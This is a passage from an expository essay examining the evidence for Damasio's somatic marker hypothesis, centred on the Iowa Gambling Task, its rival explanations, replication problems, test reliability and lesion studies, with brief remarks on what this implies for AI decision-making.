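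Defenders of the hypothesis have differed on how much the body matters. Damasio, in his reply to Everitt, gave it a fairly minor role in adults. Bechara and colleagues describe the central claim as that an emotion-related signal, conscious or not, helps people act on what they know. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (2018), a later article that revisits the body loop, calls the loop a key aspect of the theory. The six patients with autonomic failure are a serious problem for the theory if that is right, but a much smaller one if the brain usually bypasses the body.

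But if the body matters less, it is less clear why the signal has to be somatic. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls objected that the brain must already have judged an option to be bad before it can trigger the matching bodily state, and so could act on that judgment directly. Dunn and colleagues report that Damasio's group had anticipated this objection and answered that evolution had produced an old and effective system, and that people need powerful markers to make complex choices manageable. The age of the system may explain why people use bodily signals, but it doesn't show that nothing else could serve the same purpose.

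Dunn and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning algorithms can choose under uncertainty without a body. Researchers in Iowa used one to model the card game without referring to somatic markers. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the algorithm describes mathematically what markers do. In that case, a somatic marker is the human form of something like the value function that Patel and Sutskever discussed. Patients like EVR would then be some evidence that people need a learned sense of how well things are likely to go, and weaker evidence that this sense has to be an emotion.

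## The Iowa Gambling Task and the rival explanations of its results

The Iowa Gambling Task (IGT) gave Damasio's group their first laboratory test that EVR failed. It became the best-known experimental support for the somatic marker hypothesis, and researchers have argued ever since about why people with vmPFC damage do badly at it. If they do badly because they lack emotional signals, the task supports the second step in the argument from EVR to AI, that the loss of emotion caused the bad decisions. But several other impairments could lead to the same scores.

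### How the decks pay

A player starts with a $2,000 loan in play money and draws cards from four decks that look alike, trying to make as much profit as possible. The player can change decks at any time and does not know that the game will end after 100 cards. Every card from deck A or B pays $100, and every card from C or D pays $50. Some cards also carry a penalty, and the researchers set the size and position of each penalty in advance.

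The decks that pay more also have larger penalties. Ten cards from deck A bring in $1,000, but five of them carry penalties of $150 to $350, which add up to $1,250. Ten cards from deck B also bring in $1,000, and one of them carries a penalty of $1,250. Ten cards from deck C or D bring in only $500, but the penalties come to just $250, spread over five cards in deck C and all on one card in deck D. So for every ten cards:

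- Deck A or B: 10 × $100 − $1,250 = −$250
- Deck C or D: 10 × $50 − $250 = +$250

On average, a card from a losing deck costs $25 and a card from a winning deck earns $25. Researchers usually report a net score, the number of cards from the winning decks minus the number from the losing decks. Multiplying this score by $25 gives a player's approximate expected profit. A player who takes 60 cards from the winning decks and 40 from the losing ones has a net score of 20 and should finish about $500 ahead. Someone who picks at random should score about zero and break even.

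These averages hide the order of the cards. The full sequence, which Chiu and Lin (2007) print in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, gives the following running totals for a player who takes cards from only one deck:

| Cards taken | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +$200 | +$200 | +$100 | +$100 |
| 4 | +$250 | +$400 | +$150 | +$200 |
| 8 | +$150 | +$800 | +$250 | +$400 |
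| 9 | $0 | −$350 | +$250 | +$450 |
| 10 | −$250 | −$250 | +$250 | +$250 |

After eight cards, deck B has earned the player $800 and looks like the best deck by far. The ninth card pays $100 but costs $1,250, which leaves the player $350 down. The next four cards bring the total to +$50, and then the fourteenth costs another $1,250. Players who came to prefer deck B early therefore have to unlearn that preference, and many healthy people never fully do. Deck A is less misleading, but it also shows no overall loss until the tenth card.

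The designers wanted a game in which, as in much of life, people have to rely on estimates. They asked healthy people with superior memory and IQ to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, but even these players could not work out what each deck earned or lost. But later instructions, which Chiu and Lin reprint, tell players that some decks are worse than others and that they can win by avoiding the worst ones.

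### Three experiments in Iowa

In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) gave the game to EVR, six similar patients, 44 healthy people and nine people with damage in other parts of the brain. The healthy players tried all the decks, went back to A and B for a while, and then mostly settled on C and D. EVR and the six similar patients started out the same way but kept returning to A and B. The nine people with damage elsewhere played about as well as the healthy group, although several had memory problems. EVR played three more times over the following months without improving, while five healthy people who repeated the game got better.

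All the patients with vmPFC damage were already known for making bad decisions, as in the experiment with pictures of disasters. The result therefore shows that the game can detect people like EVR, but it doesn't show how often vmPFC damage leads to a low score.

Bechara and colleagues considered three reasons for the patients' low scores. The patients might be so attracted to the $100 wins that penalties didn't deter them, they might not mind penalties at all, or they might ignore everything except the immediate prospect. The researchers tested these explanations with a reversed game, in which every card carried a penalty, some also brought a reward, and the decks with the larger penalties made money overall. The patients did badly again, this time because the immediate penalties influenced them more than the later rewards. Immediate penalties should not have deterred people who craved rewards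 or did not mind penalties. The researchers concluded that the patients had a kind of "myopia" for the future.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, object that the game has no delayed outcomes, since a player who turns over a card with a penalty pays it at once. Even someone who cared only about the next card could therefore do well by using earlier cards to judge which deck's next card was likely to be best. A statistical model of the patients' choices suggested that they relied mainly on the latest outcome and gave little weight to older ones. Consistent with this, they left a deck after a large loss, as healthy players did, but went back to it sooner. The patients may therefore have seemed to neglect the future because they were bad at using past outcomes.

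The 1994 experiment could not show whether the patients lacked somatic markers or could not keep possible outcomes in mind for long enough. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) reports the Iowa group's measurements of skin conductance in 7 patients with prefrontal damage and 12 healthy people during the game. Both groups reacted after they won or lost money. As the game went on, the healthy players also began to react in the seconds before they took a card, and more strongly before taking one from deck A or B. The patients did not develop these anticipatory responses. Damasio's group took the responses to be somatic markers that warned healthy players about decks that had lost them money before.

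The group then asked whether such warnings come before conscious knowledge. *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) describes an experiment in which ten healthy people and six patients played the game. The researchers interrupted them at intervals to ask for everything they knew about the game and how they felt about it. On average, the healthy players had a "hunch" about which decks were risky by about card 50. By about card 80, seven of the ten could explain why some decks were good and others bad. The other three never could, but they still played normally. Bechara and colleagues report that healthy players began to sweat before risky choices, and to prefer the winning decks, before they had any idea what was going on. Three of the six patients did work out which decks were bad, yet they kept choosing them and did not sweat beforehand.

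The experiment seemed to show that healthy people can choose well before they know why, and that patients can choose badly even when they know what to do. The evidence for the first finding was weak from the start. Maia and McClelland point out in the *Supporting Text* to their 2004 paper that the healthy players' early preference for the winning decks was small and not statistically significant.

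### How much the players knew

Maia and McClelland suspected that such open questions had missed much of what the healthy players knew. People may not mention a guess they are unsure of, or may forget something that a more specific question would bring to mind. Maia and McClelland therefore had 20 students play the game with a detailed questionnaire and another 20 play it with the original Iowa questions. Both groups answered after the first 20 cards and then after every ten.

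On the questionnaire, players rated each deck and estimated its average result, how much it paid, how many cards in ten carried a penalty, and how large the penalties were. They also named the deck they would pick if they had to stay with it for the rest of the game. The researchers could then check whether a player's figures were good enough to guide a choice. If a player said that deck B paid $100 a card and that one card in ten cost $1,250, the implied average result was $100 − (1/10 × $1,250) = −$25. The check was only whether the player had this information, so the player did not have to do the sum during the game.

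Maia and McClelland also redefined a good choice as one from either of the two decks with the best average results for that player so far. They did this because decks A and B pay best at first, so a player who prefers them early on is not making a mistake.

From the first round of questions onward, most players could name one of their two best decks. They knew which decks were good more reliably than they chose from them. Almost everyone who was choosing well when questioned could also give figures that justified the choice. Of the two notable exceptions, one student seems to have given up and played at random after a second $1,250 loss from deck B, and the other gave figures that pointed the wrong way but explained in words why the decks were good or bad.

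Answering the detailed questions takes some thought, so it might have taught the players something. Players were especially likely to pick one of their best decks right after a round of questions. But over the whole game, the students given the detailed questions averaged 63.6 cards from C and D, compared with 58.6 for those given the original questions. This difference could easily be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with a real benefit of up to 14 cards.

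These students were not unusually good at understanding the game either. When three raters judged answers to the original Iowa questions by criteria close to the original ones, about 60 percent of the students never reached a full understanding, compared with 30 percent in Iowa. Similar students at the same university therefore appeared to know much more when the questions were specific than when they were vague. This is good evidence that the 1997 experiment underestimated what its players knew.

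In their 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues did not dispute that. They answered that the somatic marker hypothesis does not require players to be ignorant, only that an emotional signal helps them act on what they know. They added that the hypothesis was older than the card game and rested mainly on other studies of patients. They also thought the new results helped their case, because players who knew which decks were good did not always choose them. Maia and McClelland (2005) had a simpler explanation, which was that a player who is still unsure about the decks has good reason to try the others now and then, because that is the only way to learn more about them.

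Dunn and colleagues call the Iowa group's answer a retreat, because the group had earlier stressed that unconscious signals guide players before conscious knowledge does. They are right about what the group had said about the game, and the title of the 1997 paper makes the same claim. But Damasio had already allowed for conscious markers in *Descartes' Error*, so the group had changed its case for the hypothesis more than the hypothesis itself.

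The two sides also disagreed about timing. According to Bechara and colleagues, healthy players began sweating before risky choices too early in the game for conscious knowledge to be the cause. Maia and McClelland reexamined their own data and found that by card 50, at least 80 percent of their players knew that the $50 decks were better, whichever measure they used. They also reported no statistically significant evidence that skin responses were stronger before the $100 decks any earlier than card 50. Knowledge may therefore have caused the sweating. Neither experiment combined the detailed questions with skin measurements, so neither establishes whether knowledge or sweating came first in the same person.

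Maia and McClelland acknowledge that players may know which deck is better without that knowledge driving their choices. They suggest testing this by giving players a second task that occupies their working memory. If unconscious signals are enough to guide the choices, the second task should do little harm to performance.

Dunn and colleagues review such experiments and report mixed results. In two, people who had to remember strings of digits did worse at a modified, harder version of the game and developed weaker anticipatory responses. In a third, 75 people played the original game with no extra task, while repeating a word, or while producing random numbers. All three groups learned at about the same rate, although the group with no extra task tended to do a little better. So conscious reasoning seems to help in some versions of the game, but people may not need all of their working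 memory for the original.

These criticisms don't refute the second finding from 1997, that some patients knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. Only three patients showed it, but it resembles EVR's remark that he still wouldn't know what to do after listing his options. Bechara and colleagues asked why these patients did not sweat before bad choices if knowledge made healthy players sweat. Maia and McClelland had already suggested in 2004 that the damage might cut off knowledge from both the systems that control action and those that control sweating. The patients would then neither sweat before bad choices nor act on what they knew, even if sweating played no part in anyone's choices.

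### Unlearning an early preference

Maia and McClelland also proposed that the patients had trouble with reversal learning, the ability to change a learned response when its results change. Players need this ability when a deck that has paid well starts to lose. Such trouble would explain why the patients learned to like decks A and B, as other people did, but then kept going back to them.

Earlier experiments had shown problems of this kind. In one by Rolls and colleagues, two patterns appeared one at a time on a touch screen. Participants earned a point for touching one pattern and for leaving the other alone, and lost a point for doing the opposite. Once participants had learned the rule, the researchers reversed it. Patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes could report that the rule had changed but went on responding in the old way. The Iowa group objected that the damage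 in these patients extended further to the side than in its own patients. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah then found the same problem in people with damage only in the vmPFC, who learned the first rule normally but had trouble when it was reversed.

Fellows and Farah (2005) tested the idea on the gambling task itself in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*. They changed only the order of the cards within each deck, so that decks A and B no longer looked better at the start. People with vmPFC damage then played about as well as healthy people.

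Fellows and Farah also studied patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes. These patients did badly on the original game too, but Fellows and Farah concluded that their underlying problem was different. Damasio's group agreed that such damage can lower scores, and attributed this effect to poor working memory and other cognitive problems.

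The result for the vmPFC patients is a serious problem for the somatic marker account of the game. Decks A and B still lost money overall, so players still had to learn to avoid them. If the patients had no markers to help them do so, a new card order should not have made them play normally. Studies of brain damage usually have few patients, so a small remaining impairment could have gone unnoticed, but the large impairment that made the game famous had disappeared.

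The version of the game in which every card carried a penalty does not clearly count against this explanation. The winning decks in that version had larger penalties, so they probably looked worse at first. Patients who had trouble changing an early preference could have failed that version too.

Among other defences of their account, Bechara and colleagues argued that a person needs some signal to stop a response that used to pay, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. If so, impaired reversal learning would be one result of losing markers. This could explain why patients failed the original game, but not how they learned to avoid the losing decks in the reordered version. To account for both results, defenders would have to say that markers matter mainly when people need to change their minds, which is a much narrower claim than Damasio's.

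Maia and McClelland also doubted that the stop signal involves the body. The vmPFC connects directly to the striatum, an area deep in the brain that helps select actions, and damage to the connected parts of the striatum also impairs reversal learning. The vmPFC could therefore change a person's behavior through this connection, without first producing a bodily reaction for the brain to detect.

Another defense was that many patients with vmPFC damage, EVR among them, do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule also changes. But in that test, a person who has been sorting cards by color has to start sorting them by shape, whereas in reversal learning the choices stay the same and the good one becomes bad. Maia and McClelland cite evidence that the two abilities depend on different parts of the frontal lobes, so EVR's good result doesn't show that he could have unlearned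 a preference for deck B.

The Iowa group's claim that the game requires more than reversal learning has better support. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (Wright and Rakow, 2023) describes a later experiment in which people with schizophrenia played the usual 100 cards, then three rounds of 40 cards, with the good decks changed before each round. Patients with severe "negative" symptoms, such as a lack of motivation, learned the original game about as well as healthy people but did little better than chance after the changes. If they had a general problem with reversal learning, it did not stop them from learning the original game. Dunn and colleagues suggest that the problem might have been mild and become noticeable only after repeated changes. People with schizophrenia and people with vmPFC damage could also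 fail for different reasons.

Reversal learning cannot explain everything that goes wrong after vmPFC damage either. People with this damage sometimes have inconsistent preferences, and in an earlier experiment that Henri-Bhargava describes, they chose between real foods in ways that did not get them what they valued most. These choices did not require them to abandon a preference that was no longer rewarded. Such patients may have some difficulty judging what they want, and more difficulty changing their choices when the rewards change. The gambling task, with its original card order, does not separate these two difficulties.

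### What sweating before a choice might mean

The skin conductance results are the most direct evidence that bodily signals are involved in the game. Dunn and colleagues found that other laboratories had generally confirmed that healthy players sweat more before taking cards from the losing decks. But those decks also have the largest wins and penalties, so the sweating might reflect how much is at stake rather than whether a choice is good.

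Tomb and colleagues separated these possibilities in 2002 by giving the winning decks the larger wins and penalties. Players still preferred the winning decks, but now they sweated more before choosing from them, as we would expect if sweating tracks the size or uncertainty of the outcome.

The Iowa group replied that somatic markers can be positive too, so a strong response before a good choice could be an incentive. They also suggested that it could be a warning of a large penalty that players overruled because they knew the deck was good overall. Either could be true, but as Maia and McClelland point out, if a strong response can mean "take this" or "avoid this", a player needs another signal to tell which. The Iowa group had not shown that the body supplies one, and skin conductance generally does not distinguish well between pleasant and unpleasant feelings.

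The researchers also recorded these responses only before cards that players went on to take. When a healthy player sweated before taking a card from deck B, the supposed warning did not prevent the bad choice. A defender could say that many other warnings did prevent bad choices but went unrecorded because the player chose another deck. Players may also think about several decks before picking one, so a response need not relate to the deck they finally choose. Healthy players also take most of their bad cards early in the game, when novelty could make them sweat more.

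Some experiments link the responses to good play, but not consistently. Crone and colleagues tested 96 students on a modified version of the game and divided them into three groups by how well they played. Only the best third sweated more before bad choices than before good ones. The middle third learned the game without this difference. So the responses may help some people, or may be a by-product of understanding the game well, but people don't seem to need them to learn the game. Suzuki and colleagues tested 40 students in Japan and found that responses before risky choices did not increase during the game and were unrelated to how many risky cards the students took. Students who reacted more strongly after outcomes tended to learn more. Crone's group, by contrast, found that good play was related to responses before choices but not to reactions after outcomes.

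In an experiment using a simplified version of the task, monkeys' skin responses came after they had chosen, while they were waiting for the reward. If the same is true of people, a response that appears just before someone takes a card may come from a decision the person has already made. Skin conductance changes too slowly to separate the moment of choosing from the wait for the result.

Wright and Rakow used a simpler game to test whether these responses help people change their minds. In each of two experiments, 36 people chose repeatedly between two "money machines" that paid out or took away ten points. One machine was better at first but became the worse one after 40 turns, and the players weren't told. In the longer experiment, the better choice changed again after 120 turns. People learned which machine was better and adapted to the changes, though they chose less well afterward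 than before. Sweating before a choice did not reliably predict a good choice in either experiment. The samples were too small to rule out a weak effect, and the players could see what the other machine would have paid, which the Iowa players could not. Still, a bodily "stop" signal should have been useful in this game.

Together, the studies make it fairly likely that healthy people react physically to what is at stake before risky choices, and that patients with vmPFC damage do so less. The studies don't show that this reaction improves anyone's choices. Sweating could result from knowledge, anticipation or risk while something else guides the choice.

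### What a low score can show

A low net score shows that a person did not learn to prefer the winning decks in a game where first impressions are misleading. According to Dunn and colleagues, researchers have linked scores to outcomes outside the laboratory, such as how safely HIV-positive men with drug problems behaved sexually and how well people with obsessive-compulsive disorder responded to medication. When patients with vmPFC damage score much lower than people with most other kinds of brain damage, that is good evidence that the region contributes something the game requires.

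A low score is poor evidence that a particular person has vmPFC damage. *Dissociable processes underlying decisions in the Iowa Gambling Task* lists studies of people who scored poorly after damage to the amygdala, the striatum or the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. *It's All in How You Think About It* adds people with bipolar disorder, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, drug addiction and several other conditions. About one healthy adult in five also takes more cards from the losing decks than from the winning ones.

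A low score also doesn't show what went wrong. The person may have forgotten earlier outcomes, found it hard to give up deck B, not cared much about losing play money, or enjoyed larger bets. Sanfey and colleagues examined the last possibility with decks that were equally profitable but whose results varied by different amounts. Healthy players mostly avoided the more variable decks. Some patients with vmPFC damage did too, but others strongly preferred them. A taste for risk might therefore explain some patients' low scores, but not everyone's.

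Inferring missing emotion from a low score is especially doubtful, because either can occur without the other. RMB, a patient with damage to the left frontal lobe, did badly on the game although his reported feelings and bodily responses to emotional pictures were normal. The six people with pure autonomic failure played well although they no longer produced skin conductance responses. Neither case is decisive, because RMB might still have lacked the learned signals that the game calls for, and the people with autonomic failure still felt emotions. But a researcher who had only their scores would have misjudged whose emotional responses were impaired.

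The results with reordered cards also make it unlikely that people with vmPFC damage have no value function at all. They could learn from wins and losses which decks were worth choosing, as long as they did not first have to unlearn something else. They seem to lack the ability to revise their estimates quickly enough when the evidence changes. An AI agent would need that ability too, but the card game gives little reason to think that only emotion could provide it.

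Net scores on the game are even weaker evidence about indecision, because someone who agonized over every card could get the same score as someone who chose at once. EVR did complete the game four times, so he was at least able to make 400 choices.

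## Replication, reliability and publication bias

The Iowa group reported that healthy players learn to avoid decks A and B, while people with vmPFC damage don't. Later studies have made the claim about healthy players less certain, because many of them avoid deck A but keep choosing deck B, where penalties are large but rare.

### Healthy players who like deck B

Lin, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Reexamining the Validity and Reliability of the Clinical Version*, had 72 students in Taipei play the game three times with a few minutes between games. They used the computer version sold to clinicians, in which the losing decks get worse as the game goes on. Deck B's penalty starts at $1,250, for example, and grows by $250 each time it comes up. The differences between decks that they report imply that the average student took this many cards from each:

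| Game | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18.7 | 30.5 | 23.0 | 27.8 | +1.6 |
| Second | 15.2 | 26.1 | 26.5 | 32.2 | +17.4 |
| Third | 13.5 | 22.2 | 30.9 | 33.4 | +28.6 |

In the first game, which was as long as the standard test, the students took more cards from deck B than from any other, although its lead over deck D could be due to chance. Their average net score was close to what random picking would produce. They favored the decks with rare penalties, whether or not those decks made money overall. By the third game they clearly preferred the winning decks, so they could learn which decks were good, but most needed more than 100 cards.

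These students were not unusual. *Performance of healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task* (2013), which combines two literature reviews with an analysis of eight data sets, reports that healthy people often prefer decks with infrequent losses and play very differently from one another. If they explored first and then settled on the best deck, they should switch decks less often as the game goes on, but the paper reports that they do not reliably do so.

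The net score treats decks A and B alike, so a healthy player who takes 15 cards from deck A and 40 from deck B gets −10, the same as a patient who takes 40 from A and 15 from B. If many healthy people return to deck B after losing $1,250, a patient who does the same is not behaving abnormally. The patient may still return more often than they do, or also favor deck A, but either difference would be smaller than the one the Iowa group first described.

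Bechara partly accepts this in his 2007 manual for the clinical version. As Lin and colleagues quote it, healthy people almost universally avoid deck A, but a large number of cards from deck B is "less conclusive" because healthy players can take nearly as many as patients do. The manual's norms for students allow up to 38 cards from deck B, and 39 of the 72 students met the norms for all four decks in their first game. Only eight met a standard that Lin and colleagues derived from the 1994 experiment, which requires no more than 25 cards from each losing deck and at least 25 from each winning deck.

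That second standard is too harsh. Someone who took 10 cards from deck A, 16 from B, 24 from C and 50 from D would fail it despite an excellent net score of 48. The 45 students who avoided deck A but took more than 25 cards from deck B are harder to dismiss. Bull, Tippett and Addis (2015) also note in *Decision making in healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task* that the usual criteria classify many healthy people as impaired.

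Part of the problem may be testing people on a computer. In *Iowa Gambling Task with non-clinical participants*, Overman and Pierce (2013) report that over more than a year of testing students on a computerized version of the task, they saw little or no learning. Many of the students believed that the decks affected one another, so that taking three cards from deck A might prevent a loss in deck B. The researchers then randomly assigned 578 students to five versions of the task, three of which used paper cards. Students who turned over paper cards chose better and kept improving through all 100 cards, while those who saw only a screen stopped improving after about 50. Two of the paper versions had the same payoffs as the computer versions, so the payoffs can't explain the difference.

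The Iowa group used real cards in 1994, so its healthy players may really have done better than the students in Taipei. The contrast between patients and healthy players could then be sound for the original game but weaker for the version that clinicians now buy. Researchers who compare a patient's score with published scores would have to check which version everyone played. They would also have to check the players' sex, since Overman and Pierce found that women take more cards from deck B than men do.

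### One player, two scores

Anyone who judges a patient by a single net score also assumes the patient would score about the same on another day. Psychologists check this by testing people twice and correlating the two sets of scores. A correlation near 1 means people who do well the first time also do well the second time, and a correlation of 0 means the first score doesn't help predict the second.

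Haynes, Haines and colleagues (2024), in *Test-retest reliability of the play-or-pass version of the Iowa Gambling Task*, cite studies of the original game that found test-retest correlations of only about .30. They tested a version in which the computer offers a card from one deck and the player either takes it or passes. Of the 49 students who played, 39 came back about a month later. The correlation between the two sessions was .69 (95 percent interval .45 to .81) for how often they played cards from the good decks and .49 (.22 to .67) for the bad decks. These figures are imprecise because the sample was so small.

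They also fitted a reinforcement learning model to the students' choices to estimate, for example, how quickly each student learned from gains and from losses. These estimates had correlations of .59 to .67. An earlier study that applied a similar model to the original game also found strong correlations, so the usual scoring may waste some of the information in people's choices. But the intervals were very wide, from .07 to 1.00 for learning from gains. The method also reduces noise by pulling each person's estimate toward the group average, which makes it less suitable for judging one unusual patient.

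The original game's reliability is low by the standards of many cognitive tests, but some other tests have the same problem. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* reports retest correlations ranging from .34, for a letter-comparison test, to .80, for a version of the Stroop test. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* covers three games in which people must learn by trial which option pays best, as in the card game. Its measures of how people explored their options had reliabilities between about .11 and .51 over six weeks.

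Suppose that healthy players average 20 points, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 25, and that a man scores −30, which is 50 points below average. If the correlation between one game and the next is .30, scores follow a bell curve and practice makes no difference, the best guess for his next game is 0.30 × 50 = 15 points below average, or +5, with a 95 percent range from about −42 to +52. With a correlation of .69, the best guess is about −15 and the range is about −50 to +21. So even with the higher correlation, there is some chance that a man with a very low first score would play normally the next time.

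EVR's record is more reliable than a single score, because he played four times and never improved. If any two games correlate at .30, a standard formula gives the average of four games a reliability of (4 × 0.30) / (1 + 3 × 0.30), or about .63. Patients may also be more consistent than students. Healthy people who work out the game the first time face a different task the second time, which lowers the correlation. Schneider and Koenigs cite two studies in which patients with vmPFC damage performed consistently poorly over time.

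### Pooling 25 studies

Low reliability does less harm in comparisons of groups, because much of the random variation averages out. The largest such comparison is *The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task* (Moore, Naragon-Gainey and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 25 studies of adults with acquired brain injury, including damage from accidents, strokes and tumors. The studies contained 39 samples, with 994 injured people and 1,194 healthy ones.

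Because some groups' scores vary more than others', Moore and colleagues expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a small adjustment for sample size. In one study, 27 people with tumors in the vmPFC had an average net score of −2.0, and 32 healthy people averaged 11.4. Dividing the difference of −13.4 by the standard deviation of about 18.5 and adjusting for sample size gives a *g* of −0.72. For 29 people in the same study with tumors in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, *g* was about −0.40.

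Across the 34 samples with usable total scores, *g* was −0.57 (95 percent interval −0.82 to −0.32), which is conventionally considered a moderate difference. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen injured person would outscore a randomly chosen healthy person about 34 percent of the time.

The difference also developed as one would expect if injured people learn more slowly. There was almost none in the first 20 cards, when nobody knows anything about the decks (*g* = 0.01), but it ranged from −0.28 to −0.49 in the four later blocks of 20 cards.

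The average effect of −0.57 doesn't show whether the founding experiments hold up. Moore and colleagues left out the early Iowa papers because other studies in the pool used overlapping samples. They also had to leave out Fellows and Farah's experiment, which reported its scores in a different form. In all, they left out 29 eligible studies because the necessary data were unavailable. Too few of the remaining studies gave enough detail to compare lesion locations, so the average covers many kinds of brain injury. The effect of vmPFC damage could be much larger or no larger.

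The healthy groups added further uncertainty. Their average net scores ranged from −3.5 to 31.9, a spread more than twice the typical gap between injured and healthy players. Some studies had no healthy group, so Moore and colleagues borrowed one from another study in the same country. They therefore compared five samples of stroke patients with the same 18 healthy people, who averaged 23. The stroke patients would have looked much less impaired against another healthy group from Latin America, which averaged −3.5.

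### Small studies and large effects

Small studies produce more variable results than large ones. If researchers or journals tend to publish only the impressive results, the published small studies will show exaggerated effects. In this pool, the smaller studies reported larger differences, which is a possible sign of publication bias.

Moore and colleagues adjusted for the pattern by fitting a line that relates each study's result to its sampling variance, a measure of its imprecision that shrinks as the study gets larger. Their line was:

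predicted *g* = −0.20 − 3.81 × variance

A study with 20 patients and 20 healthy people has a sampling variance of about 0.10, so the line predicts a *g* of about −0.58. With 100 people in each group, the variance is about 0.02 and the prediction is −0.28. An infinitely large study would have no sampling variance, and the prediction for it, −0.20, is the corrected estimate. Its 95 percent interval runs from −0.59 to 0.20.

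The interval includes zero, so the corrected result is compatible with no average difference between injured and healthy people. The interval only just includes the original −0.57. The evidence for an average impairment is therefore fragile, but the correction does not rule one out.

The correction is uncertain because the studies differ by much more than chance would explain. Moore and colleagues' figures imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.52. If so, most of them would lie between about −1.6 and +0.5. Some of this variation comes from the type of injury. The average *g* was −0.93 for strokes, tumors and other injuries not caused by accidents, −0.49 for accidents that doctors had confirmed, and −0.07 for head injuries that were only self-reported.

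Differences in the severity of patients' injuries can look like publication bias. One sample of nine people with frontal strokes had a *g* of about −1.9, while a sample of 52 college students who said they had once injured their heads scored about the same as other students. The smaller sample had the larger effect, but a frontal stroke is also a much more serious injury than most of those students are likely to have had. If the small studies in the pool tended to include sicker patients, correcting for publication bias would remove part of a real effect. The true average is probably closer to zero than −0.57, but there is no good reason to settle on −0.20.

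Moore and colleagues read their results more favorably, concluding that the game is sensitive to brain injury, especially when doctors have confirmed the injury or when it did not come from an accident. Their plots for the separate blocks of cards showed little sign of publication bias. Effects were also no smaller in newer studies than in older ones, which they take as evidence that healthy players' liking for deck B does not stop the game from detecting impairment.

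The unreliability of the scores is another reason the impairment could be larger than any of the pooled figures suggest. Random variation makes groups look more alike when researchers measure the gap in standard deviations. If the reliability is .30, a true gap of one standard deviation would appear as only about 0.55, the square root of .30.

That last argument applies only if there is a real difference, and the favorable conclusion relies on the uncorrected figures. Comparing older and newer studies is also a weak test. Effects would shrink over the years if healthy players had started to like deck B more, but there would be no trend if they had always liked it. Moore and colleagues' strongest evidence is the large average impairment in people with strokes or tumors, but it doesn't show why those people played badly.

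### Patients who played well

Not all studies find that patients with prefrontal damage do badly on the Iowa Gambling Task. Besnard, Allain and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-making of Prefrontal Patients with the Iowa Gambling Task*, compared 17 patients with 17 healthy people and found no difference in the usual score. The frequency of penalties did influence the two groups differently, and only the healthy people seemed to consider both how often a deck carried penalties and how much it earned in the long run.

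The same group later reported a similar result in *Discrepancy between social and nonsocial decision-making under uncertainty following prefrontal lobe damage*. Fifteen patients had trouble working out what other people were thinking and behaved inappropriately in social situations, but they played the card game normally. In Moore and colleagues' data, these patients averaged a net score of 36.5, compared with 25.5 for the 30 healthy people. The patients' average is the highest of any group in the meta-analysis, injured or healthy.

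The two papers used overlapping samples, so they count as roughly one piece of evidence. A study with 17 people in each group can easily miss a moderate impairment, but the second paper is unlikely to have missed a large one, because the patients did better than the comparison group. The Iowa group's better reply is that these patients had damage in various parts of the prefrontal cortex, and the vmPFC may have been intact in many of them.

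*Lesion mapping of cognitive control and value-based decision making* (Gläscher, Adolphs and colleagues, 2012) provides the strongest evidence that the location of brain damage matters. The study used records of 344 people with brain lesions, 165 of whom had damage in the frontal lobes, though not everyone had taken every test. An expert traced each person's lesion onto a standard brain. For each tiny cube of that brain, a computer compared the scores of people whose lesions included it with everyone else's. The researchers had adjusted the scores for language, spatial ability and memory, so a general intellectual decline is unlikely to explain the results.

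Low scores on the card game were associated with damage to the vmPFC, mainly on the left. None of the other four tests, which included the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was linked to that region, and the areas linked to those tests barely overlapped with the areas linked to the card game. This fits EVR's combination of excellent card sorting and poor gambling, without relying on patients chosen by doctors for their bad decisions. Some patients with damage in the same area had also done badly in studies of the ultimatum game and of a task about when to try new options.

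The study is not an independent replication of the 1994 experiment, because its patients came from the University of Iowa's registry and its researchers included Bechara and Hanna Damasio, who had helped run that experiment. Low scores were also associated with damage to several other frontal areas, including the right frontal pole. The method was best at detecting effects in the frontal lobes, where the most lesions overlapped, so it could have missed equally important areas elsewhere.

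Other laboratories have not always found that the same side of the brain matters. In a 2003 study that Moore and colleagues included, 24 people with damage to the right frontal lobe averaged −9, while 22 with damage to the left averaged +7 and healthy people averaged about 24. Gläscher and colleagues suggest that sex may explain such differences, since they found that damage to the right vmPFC lowered men's scores but not women's. But two-thirds of the people with right-sided damage in the 2003 study were women. The study also included people with damage outside the vmPFC, so damage to other parts of the frontal lobe may explain the result.

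Even if the map is right about the vmPFC, some patients with damage there can still play well. Across patients, the correlation between the card game score and the amount of damage to the vmPFC was −0.37, so the amount of damage accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in scores (0.37 squared). The rest reflects other damage, differences between people and the noise in a single game. A doctor who knew only that a man had a vmPFC lesion could predict that he would probably play somewhat worse than average, but could not confidently predict that he would play like EVR.

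## Comparing one patient with a control group

A patient known as MJ has damage to the vmPFC on both sides, like EVR, but he scored normally on the Iowa Gambling Task. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues tested him when he was 59 and reported the results in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (2021). Twenty-nine years earlier, he had injured the front of his head when someone attacked him from behind and he fell onto railings. He spent two weeks in a coma, improved over the next three months and went back to a fairly demanding job, which he kept. Acquaintances sometimes found him too familiar, because he would hug people he didn't know. He came to the clinic only when a new partner urged him to.

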